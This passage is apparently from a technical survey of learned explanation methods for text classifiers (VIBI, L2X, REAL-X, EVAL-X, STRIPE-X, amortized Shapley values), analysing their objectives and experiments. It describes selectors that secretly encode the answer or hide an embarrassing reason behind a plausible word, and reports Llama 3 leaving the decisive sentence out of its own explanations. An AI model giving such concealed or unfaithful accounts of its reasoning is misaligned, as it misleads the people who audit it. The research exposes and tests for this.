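We can calculate both terms for the four reviews in the previous section ("Superb acting, dull plot", "Superb acting, awful plot", "Superb film" and "Dull plot"). We compare a rule that always keeps the first word of a review with one that always keeps the second. The last column uses β = 0.1.

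| What the rule keeps | I(t, y) in bits | I(x, t) in bits | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 0.156 | 2.00 | −0.044 |
| Second word (acting, acting, film, plot) | 0.156 | 1.50 | 0.006 |
| First word (superb, superb, superb, dull) | 0.126 | 0.81 | 0.045 |

The second word preserves all the review's information about the output. It doesn't distinguish the first two reviews, but the classifier gives both 0.7 anyway. The first word loses some of that information, but reveals much less about which review it came from. The second word is better when β = 0, but the first is better once β exceeds about 0.04.

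The bottleneck therefore favours words that occur in many texts. In this corpus, it favours "superb", which the classifier uses, over "acting", which the classifier ignores. But this is a coincidence, because I(x, t) doesn't depend on the classifier. A common word that the classifier ignores would have the same advantage.

### How VIBI approximates the objective

VIBI can't calculate either term for real texts, so it replaces each with a bound. For the first term, it uses the same lower bound as L2X, with q as the approximator. For the second, it uses an upper bound:

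$$I(x,t)\;\le\; I(x,z)+C\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(p(z\mid x),\,r(z)\big)\right]+C$$

The list z records which positions in the text the selector has picked, and p(z | x) contains the selector's probabilities for them. The prior r(z) is a fixed set of probabilities that doesn't depend on the text. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

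$$D(p,r)=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{r_j}$$

Training ignores the constant C and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y\mid t)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(p(z\mid x),\,r(z)\big)\right]$$

VIBI uses the same Gumbel-softmax relaxation as L2X. With β = 0, only the first term of its objective is left, and Bang and colleagues describe L2X as this special case.

Bang, Xie and colleagues (2019) derive the bound in the supplement to a preprint with the same title, where the constant C is H(x), the total uncertainty about the text before reading it. No selection of words can reveal more about a text than the whole text does, so I(x, t) is at most H(x) for any selector. VIBI's bound is H(x) plus a quantity that is never negative, so even if training reduces that quantity to zero, the bound is no tighter than this existing limit.

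In the four-review corpus, H(x) is 2 bits. Each one-word rule always picks the same position, so the position carries no information about the review and I(x, z) is zero. The bound is therefore at least 2 bits for both rules, although the true values are 1.50 and 0.81. With a uniform prior and reviews padded to the same length, VIBI's penalty is also the same for both. Its objective therefore favours the second word for every value of β, while the true bottleneck switches to the first word as β changes.

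In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that their similar penalty has the same problem. A selector that keeps every sentence of every text reveals the whole text, even though its choices don't depend on the text.

The penalty's effect depends on the prior, which Bang and colleagues don't specify in the paper or the supplement. They say only that "proper choices" allow a formula for the divergence. If the prior is uniform, the divergence from it is zero when the selector gives every word the same probability. For a six-word text, it is 1.58 bits when the selector divides its probability equally between two words, and 2.58 bits when it puts all of it on one. The penalty then discourages the selector from concentrating its probability on particular words. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2022)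 interpret the term similarly in *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)*, writing that VIBI differs from L2X only in having an extra term that increases the entropy, or spread, of the selection.

### Does the penalty remove redundant words?

Bang and colleagues argue that limiting the number of words isn't enough to make an explanation brief. Suppose the word "great" occurs many times in a film review. The explanations "great, great" and "great, thought-provoking" both have two words, but the first repeats a word. According to Bang and colleagues, the first has more mutual information with the review, so the penalty on mutual information favours the second.

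VIBI's penalty can't make this distinction because it depends on the probabilities of positions, not on the words in them. In the review "Great cast, great script, thought-provoking ending", a selector that divides its probability equally between the first and third words picks "great, great", and one that divides it equally between the first and fifth picks "great, thought-provoking". With a uniform prior, the penalty is 1.58 bits in both cases. A different prior could favour the fifth position over the third, but it would do so in every review, whatever the words.

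Even penalising the exact mutual information would probably favour the repetition. When the selector has no randomness, an explanation contributes log₂(1/p(t)) to I(x, t), where p(t) is the share of texts that receive that explanation. If 100 out of 1,000 reviews receive "great, great" and 10 receive "great, thought-provoking", the contributions are 3.3 bits and 6.6 bits, ignoring the positions of the words. The rarer explanation is penalised more because it gives more information about which review it came from. Bang and colleagues seem to have a different quantity in mind, which is how much of the review an explanation overlaps with.

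The first term of the objective can discourage repetition, but L2X has this term too. Bang and colleagues don't count repeated words in VIBI's explanations. When they let VIBI select more patches of each image to explain a classifier of handwritten digits, it tended to add patches near those it had already selected, along with some that showed new characteristics of the digit.

### VIBI's experiments on film reviews

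Bang and colleagues tested VIBI on an LSTM that classified IMDB film reviews with 87% accuracy. They compared it with L2X, LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, which score words using the classifier's gradients. The explainers selected single words, five-word phrases or whole sentences.

The main measure was what they call approximator fidelity, the percentage of reviews for which an explainer's approximator predicts the classifier's label. LIME and SHAP have no approximator network, so their linear surrogates, restricted to the selected words, took its place. The results use β = 0.1 for VIBI:

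| Selection | Saliency maps | SHAP | LIME | L2X | VIBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 38.7 | 49.5 | 72.7 | 87.6 | 87.7 |
| Five words | 41.9 | 50.1 | 75.6 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| One phrase | 42.4 | 49.7 | 29.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| Three phrases | 41.4 | 49.1 | 67.9 | 83.3 | 83.5 |

VIBI beat L2X by at most 0.6 points, and LIME had the highest score for single words. The low scores of the other methods are hard to interpret. With two classes, random guessing would score about 50%, well above LIME's 29.0% for one phrase. A surrogate designed to use all the words can make poor predictions when most of them are removed, even if it ranked them correctly.

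These scores also allow L2X and VIBI to use more than the selected words. The approximator receives softly selected text, in which the other words still have small weights. It also averages its predictions over 12 random selections, which can contain different words. Bang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, rationale fidelity, in which the approximator receives only the top k words, sentences or phrases. VIBI's scores fell by between 9 and 18 points. The supplement gives the stricter scores for a range of values of β, including these:

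| Selection | L2X (β = 0) | β = 0.001 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 72.7 | 69.3 | 73.1 | 72.9 | 73.4 |
| Five words | 63.8 | 65.7 | 65.7 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| One phrase | 60.1 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Three phrases | 69.4 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.0 |

At β = 0.1, VIBI beat L2X in three of the table's four rows. Bang and colleagues take this as evidence that the compression term helps information to flow through the selected words alone, but the pattern of scores doesn't look like the effect of compression. For phrases, the scores changed by about 3 points between β = 0 and β = 0.001, then by less than half a point as β rose by a factor of 100,000. This suggests that something else separates L2X from VIBI here, perhaps chance differences in training. Bang and colleagues ran each method three times and reported the best result, and their error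 margins of about 0.8 points seem to reflect only the number of test reviews.

The scores at β = 100 are especially puzzling. With two classes, the selected words can carry at most 1 bit of information about the label. With a uniform prior, the penalty should therefore outweigh any gain from choosing words well, and the selector should give all words nearly equal probabilities. If the approximator can score about 65% from five almost arbitrary words, a score of 65.7% is unimpressive. Testing the approximator on randomly chosen words would settle this, but Bang and colleagues don't report such a test.

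### The approximator is not the classifier

Both kinds of fidelity measure how well the approximator predicts the classifier's output, without running the classifier on the selected words. Post-hoc accuracy, which Chen and colleagues used for L2X, is measured by running the classifier on those words. Fidelity and post-hoc accuracy can differ. In the four-review corpus, for example, the approximator can achieve perfect fidelity with "acting", a word the classifier does not use.

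High fidelity may also reveal little about the particular classifier. Liu and colleagues trained explainers of VIBI's kind on small photographs, using the correct labels instead of a classifier's outputs. Training on the labels raised accuracy from about 79% to 83–86%, depending on β, when the explainers kept a quarter of each image, but lowered it from 65–69% to 55–65% when they kept a sixteenth. Liu and colleagues conclude that explainers don't need to imitate a classifier to find useful features. The same result is a reason for caution if the goal is to learn why one classifier gave a certain answer. Most good classifiers agree on most inputs, and an approximator can match all of them by using words that predict the correct label.

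### What people could infer from the words

Bang and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge from five selected words whether a review's sentiment was positive, negative or neutral. Five workers judged each review, with 200 reviews for VIBI and 100 for each of the other methods. The study left out SHAP. The classifier had labelled all of these reviews correctly. Workers gave the classifier's answer in 44.7% of cases when they saw VIBI's words, compared with 35.6% for L2X, 34.2% for saliency maps and 33.8% for LIME.

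The supplement also gives the other answers, which change the picture:

| Method | Same as the classifier | Opposite | Neutral | Same, leaving out neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 34.2% | 23.6% | 42.2% | 59% |
| LIME | 33.8% | 17.4% | 48.8% | 66% |
| L2X | 35.6% | 18.8% | 45.6% | 65% |
| VIBI | 44.7% | 33.1% | 22.3% | 57% |

Workers shown VIBI's words chose a side more often, but they also chose the wrong side much more often than with any other method. Among workers who didn't answer "neutral", VIBI had the lowest rate of agreement. Bang and colleagues say LIME's words rarely led workers to the wrong side because LIME tended to select words such as "that" and "the", which made workers answer "neutral". This doesn't explain why LIME did better than VIBI when workers did choose a side.

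### Bottlenecks that control length

Paranjape and colleagues avoid the gap between approximator and classifier by making them the same network. They jointly train a selector that chooses sentences and a classifier that uses only those sentences. This method can't explain an existing black-box model, but it guarantees that the rest of the text affects the answer only through the choice of sentences.

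Paranjape and colleagues' penalty also has a clearer purpose than VIBI's. It controls how much text the selector keeps by comparing the probability of keeping each sentence with a target π. If π is 0.2, the penalty is 1.65 bits for a sentence that the selector keeps with probability 0.9, and zero for one that it keeps with probability 0.2. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, with a target of 20%, the selector kept 22% of sentences. With a rival penalty on the number of sentences, it kept only 4%. Paranjape and colleagues criticise VIBI for offering no such control, though VIBI's users can set k.

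In their derivation, the penalty initially includes a second term, which is larger when the selector keeps more surprising content. They drop this term as a constant, assuming that the selector's probabilities average π and are unrelated to how surprising the text is. A selector that prefers distinctive sentences would violate this assumption. Their final penalty, like VIBI's, doesn't measure the content of the selection.

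Using BERT on film reviews, the bottleneck method reached a classification score (F1) of 84.0, compared with 81.8 for the best rival penalty and 91.0 for a model that read the whole review. Its agreement with the sentences people had marked was 39.6, against 34.4 for the rival. Selecting every sentence would have scored 47.3 on agreement. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) later used this bottleneck as one of its models for text.

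*Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler, 2019) penalises the content itself in images, using an additional network to estimate how much information the visible pixels contain. On photographs of house numbers, where the task was to count the digits, strong compression made the selector hide the digits and show the area around them. Digits have many sharp edges and so contain more information than a plain wall, and the shape of the gap was enough to count them. A penalty that measures content correctly can therefore make an explainer hide the features a person would want to see.

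More recent work has put bottlenecks inside image models. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) builds them into a vision transformer during training to limit the information passed between parts of an image. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) criticises earlier methods that add a bottleneck to a trained network, because different values of β can give entirely different explanations. It also objects that the divergence is never negative, so these methods can't show which features count against a prediction. VIBI shares this second limitation. If it selects "dull" from a positive review, its output doesn't show that the word lowered the probability. It is unclear whether VIBI's selected words change with β, since similar fidelity scores can come from quite different words.

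## Can a learned explainer miss features too?

L2X and VIBI each train a selector and an approximator together, so each network adapts to the other. This can cause omissions that more training texts won't correct. In the earlier corpus of four reviews, for example, the approximator learned the wrong output for "dull".

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed how extreme this can become in explainers that train both networks together, including L2X and a 2018 method called INVASE. INVASE's selector gives each feature its own probability of selection, and training penalises every selected feature instead of fixing the number of features, k. Covert and colleagues note that INVASE learns from the true labels, not a black-box model's outputs, so they regard its approximator as the model it explains.

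### Encoding the answer in the choice of words

A selector reads the whole text, so it can work out the classification itself and signal it through its choice of words, which researchers call encoding. For example, it could keep the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one. It would then keep "long" from the positive review "Long film, dull plot, superb acting". The approximator would learn that a first word means "positive" and a second word means "negative", and would be right every time. But a person who saw "long" as the explanation would learn nothing about the classifier.

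Jethani and colleagues' Lemma 1 shows that some learned explainers select at most one feature from each input if training finds the best solution. It covers explainers that train both networks together, with a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. The lemma assumes that the input fully determines the class and that there are no more classes than features.

The proof works by counting the selections that can signal a class. A selector that keeps at most one feature has D + 1 possible selections, one for each feature and one for keeping nothing. Since D is at least K, the selector can use a different selection for each class. The approximator can then predict the class perfectly from the selection, and keeping more features would only increase the penalty.

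A similar argument works when the classifier outputs probabilities, because each selection can stand for a different probability. Reviews in Chen and colleagues' experiment averaged 231 words. In a review of that length, the explainer could convey the output to within about 0.2 percentage points by choosing a single word.

L2X doesn't quite fit the lemma, because it uses a fixed k instead of a penalty. Jethani and colleagues argue that its objective has the same weakness if the user sets k to the smallest number that allows the best predictions. L2X's approximator for film reviews also averages the word vectors, so the positions of the words don't affect its output. But L2X could still learn a code in which "a" means positive and "the" means negative, since most reviews contain both words.

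The lemma describes the best solution, which training may not find. L2X's post-hoc accuracy of over 90% on film reviews suggests that the selected words themselves were informative in most cases, because the original classifier had never trained with the selector and could not have learned an arbitrary code from it. VIBI's fidelity scores don't provide this evidence, because they come from an approximator that did train with the selector.

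### Leaving out the word that decides how to read the others

A selector can also choose relevant words but leave out the word that makes them relevant. Suppose a website collects reviews such as "Film, book: superb, dull, respectively". In reviews that end with "reversed" instead, the first adjective describes the book and the second describes the film. Each adjective is "superb" or "dull", and all combinations are equally common. The classifier outputs 0.9 if the film is superb and 0.1 if it is dull.

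The last word, "respectively" or "reversed", is a control-flow feature. It matters in every review because it determines which adjective counts. But a selector can use it to pick the adjective that describes the film, then leave it out of the selection. The approximator only has to learn to predict 0.9 from "superb" and 0.1 from "dull", so including the last word would not improve its predictions.

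Lemma 2 gives the general result. Suppose a decision tree generates the labels, and each branch ends in a rule that uses its own distinct set of features. If the penalty grows with the number of selected features, the best solution leaves out every feature that only decides between branches. The proof compares a selector that keeps all the features on the relevant branch with one that keeps only those in the final rule. Both allow equally good predictions, since the set of selected features already reveals which branch applies, but the second has a lower penalty because it selects fewer features.

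The condition about distinct sets matters for text because a word like "not" can change how the classifier treats another word. If the selector kept only "good" from both "good" and "not good", the approximator could not tell them apart. Lemma 2 therefore doesn't imply that a selector will leave out "not", although a selector could still do so and convey the difference through some other word.

### Training the approximator on random selections

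Jethani and colleagues' remedy is to stop the approximator from adapting to the selector. They train it on random subsets of features, keeping each feature with probability one half:

$$\max_q\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\log q(y\mid x_r)\right]$$

Here x_r is the input with only the random subset r visible. Because r is chosen independently of the input, the best possible q gives the correct average for every subset. Jethani and colleagues use such a network in a test, EVAL-X, and in a learned explainer, REAL-X. EVAL-X runs the network on the features an explainer has selected and checks how well it predicts the label. REAL-X trains a selector to choose features from which such a network predicts the label well, with a penalty for each selected feature.

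The film and book reviews show the difference. As in the earlier discussion of L2X, the table gives the label's average code length in bits, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Words kept | Approximator trained with the selector | Approximator trained on random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| The film's adjective | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Always the first adjective | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Always the last word | 1.00 | 1.00 |
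| The film's adjective and the last word | 0.47 | 0.47 |

An approximator trained on random subsets learns to output 0.7 for "superb" as the first adjective, because in half of those reviews the adjective describes the book. With this approximator, adding the last word shortens the code by 0.17 bits. Selecting the last word therefore improves REAL-X's objective if the penalty for one more word is smaller than that gain.

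In their best-known experiment, Jethani and colleagues explained the classification of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They seem to have used the true labels as targets, not the outputs of an existing classifier. For each explainer, they chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of the accuracy of a model that saw the whole image.

| Explainer | Accuracy of its own approximator | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
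|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X selected a single pixel per image. Its approximator identified 96.0% of the digits, but EVAL-X identified only 11.4%, about as many as always guessing the same digit would. The pixel's location must have conveyed nearly all the information. BASE-X is a version of REAL-X that trains both networks together, so its low score suggests that separate training accounts for REAL-X's advantage.

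The rule for choosing settings probably exaggerates the gap between L2X and REAL-X. Jethani and colleagues tried L2X with between 1 and 200 pixels, and the rule selected one pixel because encoding made it sufficient. No method could identify most digits from a single pixel's brightness. The experiment shows that L2X can encode, but not how much it would encode with 50 pixels.

They also used three synthetic datasets with eleven features, in which one control-flow feature decided which of two formulas generated the label. The table shows how often each explainer selected that feature:

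| Explainer | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3% | 31.2% | 61.5% |
| INVASE | 41.1% | 47.2% | 37.6% |
| REAL-X | 100% | 100% | 100% |

L2X selected four features on the first two datasets, and four features chosen at random would have included the control-flow feature 36% of the time. On the third dataset it selected five, enough to include the control-flow feature and the four in the formula. L2X has no penalty for extra features such as this one, which may explain the higher rate.

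The tradeoff is that REAL-X selected more irrelevant features than INVASE. Between 2.6% and 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.1% to 3.1% for INVASE (L2X had about 20%). Jethani and colleagues attribute this tradeoff to the need to predict well from random selections.

EVAL-X's accuracy scores also barely reflected the missing feature. On the first dataset, REAL-X scored 68.6% and L2X scored 68.4%, although L2X had left out the control-flow feature in three quarters of cases. ROC-AUC, the ranking measure used earlier, showed the difference more clearly, at 0.774 for REAL-X and 0.742 for L2X.

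The network behind EVAL-X must handle every possible subset of the features, which is hard. Eleven features have only 2,048 subsets, so Jethani and colleagues could check the network by training a separate model for each one. EVAL-X's ROC-AUC scores were at most 0.03 lower than those of the separate models. A 231-word film review has far too many subsets for this check. If training keeps each word with probability one half, the chance that it keeps ten or fewer is about 3 × 10⁻⁵³. The network would practically never train on selections as short as L2X's, so these would be off-distribution for it too. Drawing the number of words first, as LIME does, would produce such short selections about once in twenty draws.

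Jethani and colleagues tested the explainers on the digits, the synthetic data and chest X-rays, but not on text. Two radiologists strongly preferred REAL-X's selections on the X-rays.

### Keeping the words that agree with the answer

Arbitrary codes are easy to recognise because the selected words look irrelevant, but a selection of sensible words can hide more. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "dull", and other words tip the balance. A selector that processes the whole review can keep "superb" if the classifier predicts "positive" and "dull" if it predicts "negative". A person who sees only that plausible word can't tell that the review also contained its opposite, or which other words tipped the balance.

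Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, illustrate this with a customer's review of a book holder. The customer calls it nice and sturdy, but too expensive, with clamps that tend to fall off. In their invented explanation, the selector keeps only "nice" and the approximator outputs "positive". The explanation doesn't show whether the sturdiness mattered, because the selector may have used words it didn't keep.

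They also describe a selector that hides an embarrassing reason. A reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is short. The selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", but passes along "disappointed", having learned from human explanations that people don't give a country's name as a reason. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves more generally that explanations built around the predicted class can leave out features that count against that class, which makes the prediction look more certain than it is.

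Like post-hoc accuracy, EVAL-X's accuracy test can miss such omissions. "Superb" alone passes it if most reviews that contain the word are positive.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, turned this weakness into an experiment on film reviews. They took the label that a BERT classifier had predicted, then chose the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. They did not use the classifier in any other way. The classifier's accuracy was 92.5%, and EVAL-X achieved the following accuracy on the chosen words:

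| Words chosen | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under EVAL-X | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 91.7% | 92.4% |

Hsia and colleagues treat a drop of more than 10 points as a sign of encoding. By that standard, EVAL-X caught the one-word and five-word explanations but missed those of ten or more words. They chose the threshold themselves, and the score for ten words varied by about 5 points between versions of the evaluator, so the exact length at which EVAL-X starts to miss encoding is uncertain. They also found that someone who can query the evaluator can pass the test with one word, by choosing any word for which it gives the desired answer.

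The word "superb" is real evidence of a positive review, but the procedure would give the same explanation for any classifier that predicted the same label, whatever words that classifier relied on. A good EVAL-X score is therefore evidence that the selected words predict the label, but not that the classifier used them.

### A formal definition of encoding

These cases look quite different, and for some years there was no general definition that covered them. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, propose one. An explanation method encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

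$$P(Y\mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose }S)\neq P(Y\mid x_S)$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the label given the selected words. The left-hand side is its probability given both the words and the fact that the selector chose them. If the two differ, the selector's choice carries information about the label that the words don't.

In the reviews of films and books, the label is positive in 70% of all reviews whose first adjective is "superb". The selector keeps that adjective only when it describes the film, and the label is positive in 90% of the reviews where the selector keeps it. Because these two probabilities differ, the method encodes. If the selector also keeps the last word, both probabilities are 90% and the method doesn't encode. A method that always keeps the first adjective doesn't encode either, so a method can avoid encoding and still not give a useful explanation.

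The definition covers any method that selects words, including a list of LIME's highest scores. Suppose the classifier treats a review whose last word is missing as if it ended in "respectively". Deleting "respectively" then never changes the output, so LIME gives it a score close to zero. A list of LIME's top words would contain only the first adjective, the same word the learned explainer selects.

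Puli and colleagues also describe a selector that uses one phrase but shows another. In "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", the selector uses "not great" to identify the review as negative. It then keeps "terrible", because that word indicates a negative review more reliably on average. EVAL-X would reward this choice, even though "terrible" doesn't describe the film.

They prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score, measured by log-probabilities, never encodes. To reach that score, the selected words must imply the same probabilities as the whole text, so the fact that they were selected adds no information. But short explanations usually score lower, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. In the earlier table, for example, the film's adjective has the shortest code of the one-word selections even under random training (0.64 bits), although it encodes and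 the other two don't.

REAL-X shares this weakness. When Puli and colleagues let it select only one feature on synthetic data, its selections matched an encoding explanation on at least 80% of inputs. They also tested it on pictures of cats and dogs, in which a colour indicated which of two animal photographs determined the label. REAL-X selected one patch out of four, and its explanations were encoding across the whole dataset. Its perfect record with control-flow features in the earlier experiment therefore depended on being allowed to select enough features to include them.

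Another common test, ROAR, fails more completely. It removes the selected words and trains a new model on the rest, as in the retraining tests of LIME described earlier. Without the film's adjective, the remaining words in our reviews carry no information about the output. ROAR therefore gives the selection a perfect score, even though the selection leaves out the last word.

Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is α times the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the selected words. For the film's adjective, this information is 0.15 bits, so with α = 20, the value they use, the score falls from −0.64 to about −3.6 bits. The uncertainty about the label before reading anything is 1 bit, so an explanation that doesn't encode can't score below −1 bit here. A lower score is therefore a warning sign of encoding.

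Puli and colleagues prove that, for any explanation that encodes and any that doesn't, a large enough α ranks the encoding one lower. But the α required depends on the explanation, so slight encoding can go undetected at α = 20. STRIPE-X also needs another model to predict the selector's choices, and they warn that errors in such models can make the test's results misleading.

### What happens on real text

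Jacovi and Goldberg looked for signs of encoding in text classifiers that, like those Paranjape and colleagues built, receive only the text a selector keeps. They trained another network to guess each prediction from only the positions of the selected words. They tested two methods that train the selector and classifier together, one from 2016 and one from 2019, and a method called FRESH that trains them separately. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses, with gaps where training failed.

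| Texts | Random guessing | 2016 method | 2019 method | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| Full film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Product reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| News articles | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Newsgroup posts | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Medical evidence | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

Positions alone often gave better results than random guessing, but some of this advantage is harmless, because positions also reveal the length of a text, for example, and reviewers may tend to put their verdict in the same place. FRESH gives a fairer comparison because its separate training leaves less opportunity for a private code. The joint methods scored higher than FRESH on four of the six datasets, including by 15 points on full film reviews, and lower on the other two.

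In another test, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict the 2016 method's answers using only the length of the selected text and its numbers of capital letters and punctuation marks. On full film reviews, these predictions matched the method's answers 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the same counts from the whole review. They point out that such results show only that nothing in the method prevents the classifiers from using these signals, not that the classifiers do use them.

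*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reports more favourable results. It trained two kinds of joint models on reviews altered so that a correct explanation had to include articles, such as "the". At five selection rates, from 7% to 15% of the words, every model classified more than 97% of reviews correctly. All but one also selected the right words almost perfectly. The exception tended to select the first few words of the review, whatever they were. Joint training therefore doesn't always lead to bad selections, but accuracy alone didn't show which model had selected the wrong words. The clues in this test were very obvious, and real classifiers may rely on subtler ones.

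Puli and colleagues tested whether Llama 3, a language model from 2024, includes control-flow words when it explains its predictions on text. They gave it reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film. The second sentence of each review was either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked the model to predict the sentiment and list every word it had based its prediction on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but not the second sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective described the film.

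The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the warning level of −0.69 (both use natural logarithms). Lemma 2 predicts this omission, although here a language model was explaining its own answer, without a trained selector. The reviews were artificial, and newer models might do better.

Researchers are still working on the problem with joint training. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) argues that a selector can create a link between a piece of text and a label that are unrelated in the original data. Its method uses attacks to look for such links and trains the classifier not to learn them. The paper reports better results than other recent methods on six text datasets and two graph datasets.

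Jacovi and Goldberg suggest changing the order of the steps. The classifier first makes its prediction from the full text. A selector then looks for words that support the prediction, and the same classifier must make the same prediction when given only those words. This prevents the selector from influencing the original prediction, and an arbitrary code won't work unless the classifier happens to respond to it. The method still allows one-sided selections, such as "superb" from a mixed review. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this because they present the words as supporting evidence, not as a complete account.

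### Learned explainers that return scores

Explainers that score every word can also encode the classifier's output in those scores, just as a selection of words can. Jethani and colleagues remark that one could train a network to read an input and return the coefficients of a linear model for it, which would avoid fitting a new surrogate each time. But for "Long film, dull plot, superb acting", with an output of 0.7, the network could give "film" a coefficient of 0.7 and every other word zero. The coefficients add up to the right output, although the classifier ignores "film".

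LIME avoids this because its surrogate also has to fit perturbed texts without "film", and the classifier still outputs 0.7 for those if the other words remain. AIM should be similarly protected, since it learns from the classifier's outputs on texts with some words blanked out.

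## What other ways bring other texts into an explanation?

A network can also learn to copy the scores of a per-instance method. The per-instance method first scores several thousand texts, which is slow, and the network then learns to predict those scores from the text alone. The correct scores for a text depend only on the classifier's outputs for that text and its fragments. Training on other texts can therefore save time and reduce noise, but it can't change what the scores mean, whereas in L2X it does both.

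### Predicting Shapley values

Most work of this kind predicts Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine blanking out a whole text and then restoring its words one at a time in random order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the classifier's output at the moment the word returns:

$$\varphi_i=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

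S runs over all sets of the other d − 1 words, and f(S) is the output when only the words in S are visible.

Our invented classifier gives the review "Long, awful film" 0.2. If we put "long" back before "awful", the output doesn't change, and if we put it back afterwards, the output falls by 0.1. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, −0.05. "Awful" lowers the output by 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the order, so its value is −0.25. The two values add up to −0.3, the difference between the outputs for the full text and the blank one. Shapley values always add up like this, so ten redundant words, any one of which is enough, get 0.1 each instead of LIME's 0.007.

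An exact calculation needs all 2^d versions of the text. One approximation averages over a few random orderings, each requiring about one classifier run per word. Another, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted linear regression to random perturbations, much as LIME does.

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured how much these estimates vary. They explained BERT's predictions on 500 Yelp reviews and 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, where the classifier decides how one sentence bears on the truth of the other. On the Yelp reviews, two runs of KernelSHAP with 200 perturbations shared about one of their top five words on average. Two runs shared 2.5 words with 2,000 perturbations, and 3.4 with 25 random orderings. The three settings took 3.5, 33 and 184 seconds per review, respectively.

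Yang and colleagues then trained another BERT network to predict the scores from 25 orderings. It represents each word in its context as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and converts each embedding into a score. An explanation takes less than 0.05 seconds. The table shows how well several methods reproduced the ranking of words by the reference scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

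| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 perturbations | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 perturbations | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 2 random orderings | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 3 random orderings | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Trained network | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Trained network plus 3 orderings | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 25 orderings, run again | 0.84 | 0.75 |

By this measure, what the network has learned from thousands of other texts helps about as much as three random orderings of a Yelp review's own words, or two for an MNLI pair. Three orderings would take about 22 seconds per Yelp review, so the network saves a lot of time. It also adds something the three orderings lack, since combining the network with the orderings works better than using either alone.

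The network saves time only after a long initial computation. It needed about 5,000 training reviews to do well. Computing their reference scores, at 184 seconds per review, takes about 255 hours on one graphics card. In that time, KernelSHAP could explain about 27,500 reviews with 2,000 perturbations each.

Other texts affect explanations differently here than in L2X. The classifier ignores "acting", so the word's Shapley value is zero in every review, and a network trained on many reviews should learn to give it zero. L2X's criterion ranked the same word first in "Superb acting, dull plot" because of the other reviews that contained it. Training on many texts can also average out errors in the reference scores. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average of the noisy scores it might have received. When those scores are estimated from random orderings,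 this average is the exact Shapley value.

But the network can also make errors. Yang and colleagues trained it several times on the same data with different random seeds. The resulting networks agreed with one another at 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI, but agreed less well with the reference scores (0.61 and 0.42). Noise in the reference scores explains only part of the gap, since a standard correction for it raises the lower two figures to about 0.67 and 0.48. The networks therefore seem to make many of the same errors, which a user would not notice by comparing two networks' explanations.

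Yang and colleagues suggest that the network may miss important words that are rare, and another of their tests is consistent with this. When they masked the highest-scoring words, the classifier's accuracy fell more with the network's scores than with KernelSHAP's scores from 200 perturbations, but less than with KernelSHAP's scores from 2,000. Yet on Yelp, the network matched the reference ranking better than KernelSHAP did with 2,000 perturbations. Both results could occur if the network ranks ordinary words well but sometimes misses a decisive one.

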